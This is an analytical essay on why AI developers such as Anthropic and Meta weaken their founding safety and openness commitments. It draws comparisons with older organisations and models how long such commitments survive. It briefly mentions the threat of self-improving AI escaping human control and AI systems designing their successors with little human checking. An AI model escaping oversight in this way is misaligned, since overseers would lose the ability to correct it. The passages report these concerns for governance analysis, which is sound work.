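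The criticism peaked on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include people who rarely agree about AI, such as Nate Soares, who leads an institute that warns of human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster development.

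"Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation. It fits the 2025 footnote better, though Anthropic logged that change too. The charge about racing doesn't depend on the policy's wording.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, and that it was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay counts in Anthropic's favour on the conduct test, but nobody outside the company could have required it or can stop Anthropic from ending it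 early.

### Meta's retreat from open release

From 2023 Meta published the weights of its Llama models, which most people and companies could download and modify for free. In July 2024 Zuckerberg defended the practice in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models would be safer and would spread the benefits of AI more widely. He also argued that Meta could afford to give its models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to them, and that no single release would give up much of an advantage in such a competitive field. But that April he had told an interviewer that Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible.

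Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta then spent heavily hiring researchers for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that his thinking hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had never released everything, and that he expected it to keep sharing leading open models. But he gave reasons for holding some back, saying that releasing the largest models, which most people couldn't run, might mainly help competitors, and that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

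In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the new group's first model, without publishing its weights. Meta had previously argued publicly for openness, but now said only that it hoped to open-source future versions. Nobody outside Meta had any right to object to the change.

### The need for outside capital

Perhaps the most common explanation for such changes is money. In December 2023, just after OpenAI's board had failed to remove Sam Altman, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argued that because AI companies need such large sums, even "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" (quoted in Fried and Reiter). A company that must keep raising money has to satisfy investors each time, whoever elects its directors, because investors can refuse to fund the next stage.

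If the need for capital is the main cause, companies should weaken their commitments just before a funding round or as part of its terms, and companies with plenty of cash should keep theirs. OpenAI's restructuring fits this pattern, since its investors had made their 2024 funding conditional on it.

Anthropic's rewrite fits this explanation less well. The company already had $30 billion from a funding round it had announced twelve days before it published the new policy. Investors may have known the change was coming, and Anthropic was going to need a lot more money. But by October it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. It announced the delay to its next model only eleven days after its listing, when it had less need to please investors than ever. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading proves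 little, but these investors evidently don't punish every delay.

Meta is a stronger counterexample. It funded its AI work largely from advertising profits, and Zuckerberg held a majority of shareholder votes, so no investor could have forced him to close his models.

### Staff paid in shares

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders $5 a share more than the market price and plans to raise profits by letting the company pollute. A shareholder with 100 shares out of a billion may hate pollution, but her decision won't change the result, so she might as well take the extra $500. Enough shareholders reason this way for the bid to succeed. Directors who foresee this let the company pollute first, so that no bidder can profit by buying it and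 making that change.

The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the wrong problem when they tried to take power away from shareholders, the usual remedy. Both companies gave large stakes to their employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power, groups the note calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving or cutting off its servers.

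Shares change which risks an employee wants the company to take. Someone who lives on a salary has reason to prefer a cautious employer, which is less likely to collapse. But suppose an engineer at Alder, the invented AI company, earns $400,000 a year and holds $3 million in shares. If a six-month delay would cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $300,000, or nine months' pay. She may still support the delay, but she now has a financial reason to oppose it. At OpenAI, according to the note, the valuation at which staff could sell their shares rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year.

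This theory fits the staff revolt that brought Altman back in 2023. If shares are also the cause elsewhere, employees with more at stake should push harder for launches, and companies that pay in cash should keep similar promises for longer. The two cases here provide little evidence of either.

At Anthropic, the publicly known pressure from staff went the other way, toward safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and foreign rivals than on safety. This is weak evidence against the theory, because an employee who wants a faster launch has no need to resign or speak publicly.

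Meta's new researchers may have mattered more. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that senior members of the new lab had discussed moving to a closed model. Researchers who had come from closed laboratories may just have thought closed development was normal. Their shares are an unlikely reason, because closing one model would do little for Meta's share price, which depends mostly on advertising.

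One remedy the note considers is to give staff extra shares if the company meets safety targets, but such shares typically pay out after about three years, and the worst effects of today's research may take longer to appear. Another is to raise money by selling debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders and staff would then lose part of their stake, so they would have a reason to defend the mission. The main risk, according to the note, is that too few investors would buy such debt. Somebody would also have to rule on whether the mission had been abandoned, and Anthropic's February rewrite shows how strongly people would dispute that ruling.

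### Rivals with fewer limits

Anthropic told Business Insider that its new policy reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two companies restrain themselves, others will rush to take the business they turn down, so society gains little. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* adds that when companies loosen their commitments, AI development speeds up, which gives everyone a reason to loosen them further.

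If competition is the cause, a promise should hold while the company is far ahead or its rivals accept the same limit, and very different companies should weaken similar promises at around the same time. Something like the second pattern happened with military work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and reversed course between 2024 and 2026. These bans included Google's weapons pledge. The companies differ in legal form, ownership and funding, so a shared pressure is a better explanation than four separate failures of governance. That pressure needn't have been rivalry, though, since the US government was a customer asking all of them for help.

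Anthropic's plans in November 2026 give a rough idea of how much competition matters to it. Amodei wants all developers to be required by law to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Until then, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

Competition explains both why Meta promised to release its models openly and why it retreated from that promise. A company that trails its rivals and doesn't sell access to models can hurt them by giving away something similar to what they sell. Once Meta hoped to have the best model, the same free release would have helped its rivals. Zuckerberg had more or less said so in advance, since much of his 2024 letter was about why openness was good for Meta.

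### Founders who change their minds

Founders can also drop a promise because they no longer believe it serves its purpose. Anthropic explained its rewrite this way, attributing it to mistaken predictions, such as how clear the thresholds would be and what governments would do, rather than to caring less.

Outsiders can rarely check directly whether a founder holds a stated belief. Private notes written before the promise became expensive to keep would help, and lawsuits sometimes make such notes public, as happened at OpenAI. Otherwise the best evidence is what the founder does when acting on the belief costs the company money.

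In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's theory of how it does good hasn't changed. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", the company hopes to show by example that responsible practices are possible, so that other companies feel pressure to match them. He admits that this strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He still thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, though he wants it to slow down.

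A founder who believes this will see most threats to the company's lead as threats to its mission. He will therefore make many of the same decisions as a founder who only wants to win, and neither he nor anyone else may be able to tell which motive is behind them. The two motives should become distinguishable when the company gives up part of its lead. Amodei says Anthropic has done so repeatedly. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports two of his examples, that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and that it turned away companies under Chinese control. The November delay is a third. Amodei chose the first two himself, so they are not a fair sample, but they suggest that his concern about safety outlasted the promise to pause.

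Zuckerberg's values may not have changed either. His case for openness rested partly on a business calculation, so new business estimates alone could have changed his conclusion. A researcher who hopes to influence a founder should therefore ask why the founder agrees with her. If Alder's founder backs a safety rule because it attracts staff, the researcher's influence will last only as long as the rule keeps attracting them.

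### Promises that the author can rewrite

Capital, shares, rivals and new beliefs all give a company a reason to change a promise, but the company also needs the power to change it. Anthropic and Meta both had that power because neither needed the consent of any regulator, customer or court.

Commitments are harder to drop when an outsider has to agree, as two cases under similar pressure illustrate. OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake in its plan to end nonprofit control, but it had to give up the plan when two attorneys general objected. Google, which needed no outside approval, removed its ban on weapons work with a blog post.

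Companies also tend to write their promises loosely from the start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause. Some had weakened their policies over time without a clear justification.

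A company that writes its own rules can also change them after breaking them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. It deserves credit for admitting to a lapse that nobody else would have noticed, and its stated reason for the extension was sensible, since rushed tests are worse, but it was still relaxing a rule that it had broken.

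The law may encourage companies to weaken their commitments. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety policy. The threat of a fine makes a promise more serious while it lasts, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to recommend a weaker one.

Of the five explanations, competition and the freedom to rewrite commitments seem to account for most of the changes at both companies. Capital explains OpenAI's restructuring much better than either of these cases, and the argument about staff shares is plausible but largely untested outside OpenAI. Changed beliefs probably played a part at Anthropic, but they are hard to separate from competition because they were largely beliefs about what rivals and governments would do.

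### When is a change a legitimate revision?

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company should revise a promise it made under mistaken assumptions. If Alder stops for two years while three less careful companies carry on, the dangerous model may arrive almost as soon as it would have otherwise, and Alder will have no influence over it. A promise to build safeguards that nobody knows how to build doesn't protect anyone either.

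This is a good argument for changing the policy, but a weaker one for removing the pause altogether. Anthropic knew about its rivals in 2023, when it was already competing with OpenAI and Google. Rivals are also the main reason a pause hurts a developer, so a promise to pause that lapses when rivals press ahead will lapse in most of the situations it was meant for. Anthropic could have promised something smaller, such as a pause of up to two months, or one lasting until outside reviewers had reported. Its delay in November suggests it could have managed this.

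The table judges both changes by four signs that help to distinguish a revision from drift.

| Sign | Anthropic's pause | Meta's open release |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | The new policy took effect on the day of its announcement, two weeks after Anthropic reported trouble ruling out a threshold | Zuckerberg hinted at the change about nine months before the closed model |
| **Reasons** | Detailed, including an account of what had failed | Brief, and a mixture of safety and competition |
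| **Replacement of equal cost** | Reports and public goals, but no general duty to stop | A hope of opening later models |
| **Outside review** | Reviewers for some later risk reports, but no public outside review of the change itself | None |

The cost of the replacement is probably the most informative sign, because a company can give notice and reasons at little expense. Suppose Alder's old rule had a one-in-ten chance of forcing a halt that would cost $5 billion, so that it cost Alder $500 million on average. If the new rule requires reports that cost $20 million to write, Alder saves $480 million on average, however good its reasons for the change. A cheaper rule can sometimes protect people just as well, but then Alder should be able to explain how.

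By these signs, Anthropic's rewrite was partly a revision and partly a retreat, and Meta's change looks more like drift. Anthropic has since tightened its policy. In April 2026 it gave the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Earlier that month it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that does not commit it to pausing. It could make the current delay a real commitment by publishing what it must achieve before training starts and letting reviewers approved by the trustees decide whether it has.

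## How long have founders' aims lasted in older organisations?

AI developers are too young to show what happens to founding commitments over several decades. DeepMind, one of the oldest, was founded in 2010. Older organisations provide some evidence, but the best-known cases tend to be dramatic, so studies of many companies are a better place to begin.

Sociologists use the term "imprinting" for the lasting effect of early conditions on an organisation. In 1965 Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations take their form from the period in which they begin, and often keep it long afterwards. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik wrote that an organisation goes through a short period when it is easy to shape, takes on features of its surroundings, and keeps them even when the surroundings change.

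If this is right, people who want to influence a developer should start early. But founders' promises are only one influence on a young company. Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, begins with a promise about safety tests and releases a model every three months because its first investors want to see progress. Twenty years later, Alder may have dropped the promise but still release models on that schedule.

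### The Stanford study of young technology companies

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies began visiting technology firms in Silicon Valley in 1994. Each had at least ten employees, and the typical firm was about six years old. The researchers asked a founder of each firm what model of organisation they had started with, then asked the current chief executive about the present one. They classified the answers by what would tie employees to the firm, how it would select them and how it would control their work.

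Many of the answers fitted one of five models. In the "commitment" model, for example, founders hired people who suited the culture and hoped something like family feeling would bind them to the firm. In the "autocracy" model, founders paid people for specific tasks and supervised them directly.

Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared the two accounts at 156 firms. At 86 of these, the founder had started with one of the five models, and 46 still had the same one. The other 40, nearly half, had dropped the founder's model while they were still young.

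Change was much more common in firms that had hired a chief executive from outside. Of these 60 firms, 42 had changed at least one part of the model, compared with 33 of the other 96. This doesn't prove that outsiders caused the changes, since a board that already wants change may hire an outsider. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), an earlier paper from the project, found that even among firms still run by a founder, more than a third had changed part of the model.

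Employees left more often after a firm changed its founder's model. In the simplest version of the 2001 analysis, annual staff turnover works out at about 7% in a firm that kept the model and 21% in one that changed all three parts of it. (The paper reports a gap of only 3.9 percentage points because it squares the difference between two square roots instead of squaring each root before subtracting.) The extra departures seemed to be concentrated among the longest-serving employees, who are also the most likely to remember what the founder wanted, so one change may make the next easier.

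Firms that changed the model also had roughly three times the risk of failure, while hiring an outside chief executive without changing the model made no clear difference. This suggests that abandoning a founder's model harms a firm, but a shortage of money could have led to both the change and the failure. Michael Hannan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that firms often changed how they managed employees to cut costs, and that some did so under pressure from investors when money was short. The researchers allowed for differences in revenue and venture capital, but only 28 firms in the analysis failed, which is too few to rule out this explanation.

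A way of managing staff is also different from a promise to the public. The theory that Hannan and colleagues build on ranks mission as the hardest feature of an organisation to change, but its main example is a university's curriculum, which professors would defend because their jobs depend on it. A promise to limit investors' profits has no such group of employees to defend it.

### Companies that belong to foundations

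Some founders try to make their aims last by giving the company to an industrial foundation, an independent nonprofit whose main goal is to preserve a business. These foundations are most common in Denmark, where they control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland have similar owners.

A founder who transfers a company's shares to a foundation can't take them back. After that, no heirs can sell the shares and no private owners can demand dividends. In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies under other kinds of owner. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

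In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Steen Thomsen reports that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. Part of that gap comes from the law. Thomsen and colleagues explain that nobody can dissolve a foundation while its purpose is still valid, unless it goes bankrupt. An ordinary company's owners can close or merge it whenever they like.

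Companies owned by foundations are also a selected group. Suppose a thousand companies start in the same year, a hundred are still trading thirty years later, and the founders of ten of those give them to foundations. Those ten will probably outlast the average of the original thousand whoever owns them, because they had already succeeded. Comparing them with other thirty-year-old companies would help, but founders who cared enough about continuity to give up a fortune for it may also have made their companies unusually durable in other ways.

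In these cases, the aim that lasts is often the company's own survival, though employees also seem to benefit. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the evidence, reports that foundation-owned companies tend to pay employees well and dismiss them less often, but it warns that good governance "cannot be taken for granted". This is decent evidence that a patient owner can keep a business going and treat its staff well, but much weaker evidence that a foundation would give up a large share of the profits to protect strangers.

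### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben & Jerry's is a closer match for the AI developers, because it had a social purpose that could cost its owner money. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company in Vermont in 1978. In 1988 it adopted a three-part mission covering its products, finances and contribution to society. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000.

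To win the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board of eleven directors. Unilever appointed two of them and could not remove the other nine, who were independent and chose their own successors. According to Fried and Reiter, the agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand's integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

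For two decades, the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private, though the directors at times considered suing. The board says it objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If that is accurate, the arrangement passed the conduct test at least once, since keeping a factory open costs money.

The public break came in July 2021, three years after Anuradha Mittal became the board's chair. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the occupied Palestinian territory because they were inconsistent with its values. It would do this by not renewing the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Israeli law did not let him sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements, so the board could end sales in the settlements only by ending them in Israel too. But the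 chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added a line to the announcement against the board's wishes, saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement".

Politicians in Israel and the United States condemned the decision, several US states sold their pension funds' Unilever shares, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by handing over the Israeli business and permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever a week later. That December, Unilever settled by promising to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy from Palestinian almond farmers. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked its public statements, which Unilever denied. In 2025 Unilever replaced Ben & Jerry's chief executive and cut off money to its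 charitable foundation, and Greenfield quit the company.

Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws, and a new retroactive nine-year term limit removed Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the parent company's two appointees on the board. Magnum has reportedly said that it will appoint a new independent chair, who will choose new independent directors. In January 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the bylaw changes, and their lawsuit was still open when Fried and Reiter published their paper in May.

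The changes also complicate a more favourable judgement of the board. In spring 2025, van den Hoek concluded in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that the board's formal control had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises. This was a fair reading of the first 25 years. But within months, a new owner had emptied the independent seats by amending the bylaws. If the courts allow that, the board's control was never much stronger than a contractual promise.

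### Can mission guardians do too much?

The usual worry about mission guardians is that they will do too little. They depend on investors for money and on managers for information, and it is hard to reward them for pursuing something as open-ended as the good of humanity. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much. Because investors can't replace them, guardians may take drastic steps that hurt both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". Their other example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and most of them lost their own seats.

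The paper counts only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the three failed, but that count depends on a narrow definition. It leaves out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have mission-focused owners but no outside investors, and companies whose mission fits their investors' interests. This definition makes sense in a paper partly meant to warn investors, but the excluded companies are some of the most useful for judging whether founders' aims can last. Ben & Jerry's guardians also worked for two decades before they failed, as the paper acknowledges.

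The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. According to the paper, the company lost almost $10 billion of its market value soon after the announcement, while Gioino reports a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever released disappointing results the same week. The states that sold their shares held almost $1 billion worth, less than 1% of the company. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive later resigned, but by then he had failed to buy a large consumer health business and had an activist investor on his board. The dispute clearly cost Unilever something, though probably much less than these totals.

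The claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their mission is a little too strong. Ben & Jerry's was already on sale in Israel and the settlements before 2021, and Unilever would presumably have wanted to renew Zinger's licence, so most of what the directors objected to would probably have happened anyway. But they did make things worse from their own point of view, because their failed attempt to stop the sales turned a licence that could expire into a permanent right.

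The paper also argues that the decision fell outside the board's mission, which had historically focused on matters such as sustainability and had to be "nonpartisan". But the company's articles, quoted in the paper, also committed it to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities". One director could read that commitment as support for the boycott, while another could read "nonpartisan" as forbidding it. OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity leaves at least as much room for disagreement.

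One reason for calling OpenAI a failure is that safety-minded researchers later left, but some of them might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter claim only that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes their paper discusses.

A narrower version of their argument is more convincing. In both cases, the guardians used a power without controlling what they needed for it to work. Ben & Jerry's directors could object to a licence, but Unilever could give away the whole Israeli business. OpenAI's directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't make the staff stay. Guardians who plan for the other side's best response might avoid this mistake, though some would then decide not to act.

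Fried also argued in his interview with Gioino that people designing such a structure should imagine successors who are "not as congenial" as its first guardians. Mittal became chair of Ben & Jerry's eighteen years after the sale. The people who negotiated the agreement could not have known who would be using its powers by then, or on what issues.

### Aims that investors can share

Founders' aims have lasted much longer at the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker. Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a school for orphaned boys in 1909, and he later gave its trust his stake in the company. The trust still has about 80% of the company's votes. Fried and Reiter explain that this causes little conflict with other investors because the trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, so they also want the company to be profitable.

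Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, is similar. The foundation that controls it exists to give the company a stable base and to pay for medical research and other good causes. All the foundation's grants depend on the company continuing to make money.

At both companies, the founders' aim is mostly about where the profits go. Hershey can pay for a school without changing how it makes chocolate. AI developers' safety promises are about how a company earns its profits, so keeping them can mean selling less or selling later. The OpenAI Foundation has aims of both kinds. Its medical grants are like Hershey's school, and investors have little reason to object to them. Its power to halt a release is more like the power Ben & Jerry's board tried to use.

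Even an aim that suits investors may need an outside enforcer. In 2002 Hershey's trustees decided to sell the company for a sensible financial reason: the school's money depended on a single business. Pennsylvania's attorney general won a court order blocking the sale, and the trustees gave up the plan. The attorney general was also running for governor, and many voters in the town of Hershey feared losing their jobs, so his intervention may have protected the local economy more than the school.

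### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer with roots in the 1930s, has a history close to OpenAI's. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit company called WellPoint, kept about 80% of the shares and sold the rest to the public. Blue Cross argued at first that it owed nothing extra to charity, because the nonprofit still existed and controlled the business. Consumer groups and state officials disagreed, insisting that wealth built up in a charity had to keep serving the public.

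In 1996 the insurer became fully for-profit, and more than $3 billion went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Both still make grants to improve health in the state, but neither controls the insurer. If it raises premiums or refuses to pay for a treatment, the foundations can fund a clinic for the people affected but can't overrule the decision.

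The public did well financially from the Blue Cross settlement, since it might otherwise have received very little. But the original purpose of running a health insurer as a charity ended. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would similarly have left a well-funded nonprofit doing charitable work beside a company it no longer controlled. California and Delaware got more from OpenAI in 2025 than California had got from Blue Cross, because the OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company as well as receiving a fortune.

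### How closely do AI developers resemble these cases?

| Organisation | Founding aim | Who protected it | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | Pay for a school | A trust with most of the votes | More than a century |
| Novo Nordisk | Keep the company stable and fund research | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | About a century, counting earlier foundations |
| Ben & Jerry's | Run the business in line with a social mission | An independent board without control of money or operations | 25 years after its sale, and in dispute since |
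| Blue Cross of California | Provide health insurance as a charity | The nonprofit's board, then state officials | About 60 years as an insurer, then 30 as grants |

The aims at Hershey and Novo Nordisk have lasted longest, probably partly for three reasons. A profitable business funded the aim. The guardian held the votes itself, so it didn't have to rely on an owner's promise. The guardian also had no private owners who could sell that control and keep the money. Blue Cross shows why an outside official can matter when a guardian decides to give up control, though the official may save only the money.

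AI developers have some of these features. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can each choose most or all of a company's directors, which gives them far more power than Ben & Jerry's board had. But OpenAI and Anthropic also need much more from outsiders than Danish companies under foundations, which tend to borrow little and can grow slowly. The two AI developers have committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars, so investors and suppliers have many chances to ask for something in return.

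AI developers most resemble the companies in the Stanford study in their staff and surroundings. Those companies were also young, growing quickly and staffed by people who could easily find other jobs, and they often dropped their founders' models within a decade. Their record is a rough starting point for estimating how long an AI developer's commitments will last, because most were far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic and few had anything like a mission guardian. Hershey's century-long record is a much worse starting point, because its trustees have rarely had to choose between the school and the profits.

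## How far ahead can influence over a developer today reach?

A founder's way of running a firm is useful for as long as it lasts, but for longtermists, an AI developer's commitment matters mainly if it is still in force when the company makes choices that may be impossible to undo.

### The argument for shaping values early

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may at some point "cool, set, and become much harder to change". Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical review that quotes the passage, calls it contentious to claim that society is malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity.

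*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) breaks the value of a change into three factors. Significance is how much good the change does on average while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how much of it depends on the decision being evaluated. A researcher who persuades the founders of Alder, the invented AI company, to promise safety tests may achieve little if the promise lasts only two years. If the founders would have made the same promise without her, she achieves nothing, however long it lasts.

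Advanced AI could make influence last far longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss and to build institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years.

Some proponents acknowledge how uncertain this is. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in most important century lock in*. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that MacAskill used "lock-in" for several different things. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill also called the term awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course but never choose to.

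### A simple model of survival

Suppose a commitment has the same chance, p, of lapsing every year. The chance that it survives t years is then (1 − p)^t.

| Years until the decisive choice | Survival at 10% a year | Survival at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | Less than 0.1% |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI developers lose their commitments. The Stanford study of young technology companies gives the lower rate a little support, since nearly half of the companies lost their founders' staffing model in about six years, or roughly 10% a year.

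In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney applies the same kind of decay to changes that people hope will last thousands of years. He also includes events that would have brought about the same change anyway. If a law in year four requires every developer to run the tests that Alder promised, Alder still keeps its promise, but the researcher's influence has ended because Alder would now have to run the tests without her persuasion. If each year there is a 10% chance that the promise lapses and a separate 10% chance of such a law, her influence survives three years with probability 53% and ten years with probability 12%.

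### Uneven losses and partial survival

Tarsney's constant rate suits the far future, where nobody can foresee particular events. At a company, people can foresee some upheavals, such as a large funding round or a founder's departure. Suppose the chance of losing a commitment is 3% in a quiet year and 40% in a year with an upheaval. The commitment then has a 91% chance of surviving three quiet years, but only a 56% chance if one of the three has an upheaval. The number of upheavals before the decisive choice may therefore matter more than the number of years.

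The decisive choice will probably be an upheaval too, because keeping the commitment may be harder then than ever before. If a commitment has a 73% chance of lasting until the day before the choice, and then a 50% chance of surviving the temptation to drop it, it has only a 36% chance of affecting the choice.

When the annual risk that a commitment will fail is uncertain, the commitment is more likely to last many years than the average risk suggests. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the chance of lasting ten years is 19%, compared with 11% for a steady 20% risk. Most commitments that last will be those with a lower risk, so one that has lasted ten years deserves more trust than a new one, especially if keeping it has been expensive.

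Commitments can also survive in part. OpenAI dropped its limits on investors' returns but kept nonprofit control. MacAskill's example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have lasted more than 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". How much the remaining part is worth depends on the promise. If a developer promises 30% of its profits to charity and later cuts this to 10%, charity still gets a third of what was promised. But if it promises to halt every dangerous release and halts only one in three, either of the other two could cause a disaster.

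Influence can also move to new companies, as it did when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Suppose a commitment has a 35% chance of lasting ten years at Alder, and former staff have a 20% chance of establishing it at another leading developer. If the two chances are independent, the commitment has a 48% chance of surviving at one or both companies. They probably aren't independent, because competition that weakens Alder's commitment would also put pressure on the other developer.

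### When will the decisive choices come?

The more fragile a commitment is, the more its value depends on how soon the decisive choice comes. If a commitment has a 10% chance of being lost each year, it is about 2.6 times as likely to survive until a choice one year away as until one ten years away. If the chance is 30%, it is about 25 times as likely.

Recent evidence suggests earlier dates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation at Anthropic by the independent evaluator METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

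The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement.

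Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that if developers don't deliberately slow down, some time in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

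Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shortened his forecasts, but he is less sure that automated research would lead quickly to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

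Automating research would not by itself lock anything in, and Finnveden and colleagues caution that very stable institutions might take more time to build after AGI arrives. But some important choices could come earlier, such as whether to let an AI system design its successor with little human checking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

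Someone who doesn't know when the decisive choice will come should give extra weight to the early possibilities. Suppose it is equally likely to come in two years or in twelve. At a 30% annual loss rate, a commitment has a 49% chance of lasting two years and a 1% chance of lasting twelve, so about 97% of its expected effect on the choice comes from the early case. Even at 10% a year, the early case accounts for about three-quarters. But an early date leaves little time to gain influence or to make a founder's promise legally binding.

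Faster progress may also bring the dangerous events closer together. If Alder has to raise money four times to build the decisive model, its promise must survive four funding rounds whether they take two years or eight. In that case, an earlier date would help much less than the table suggests.

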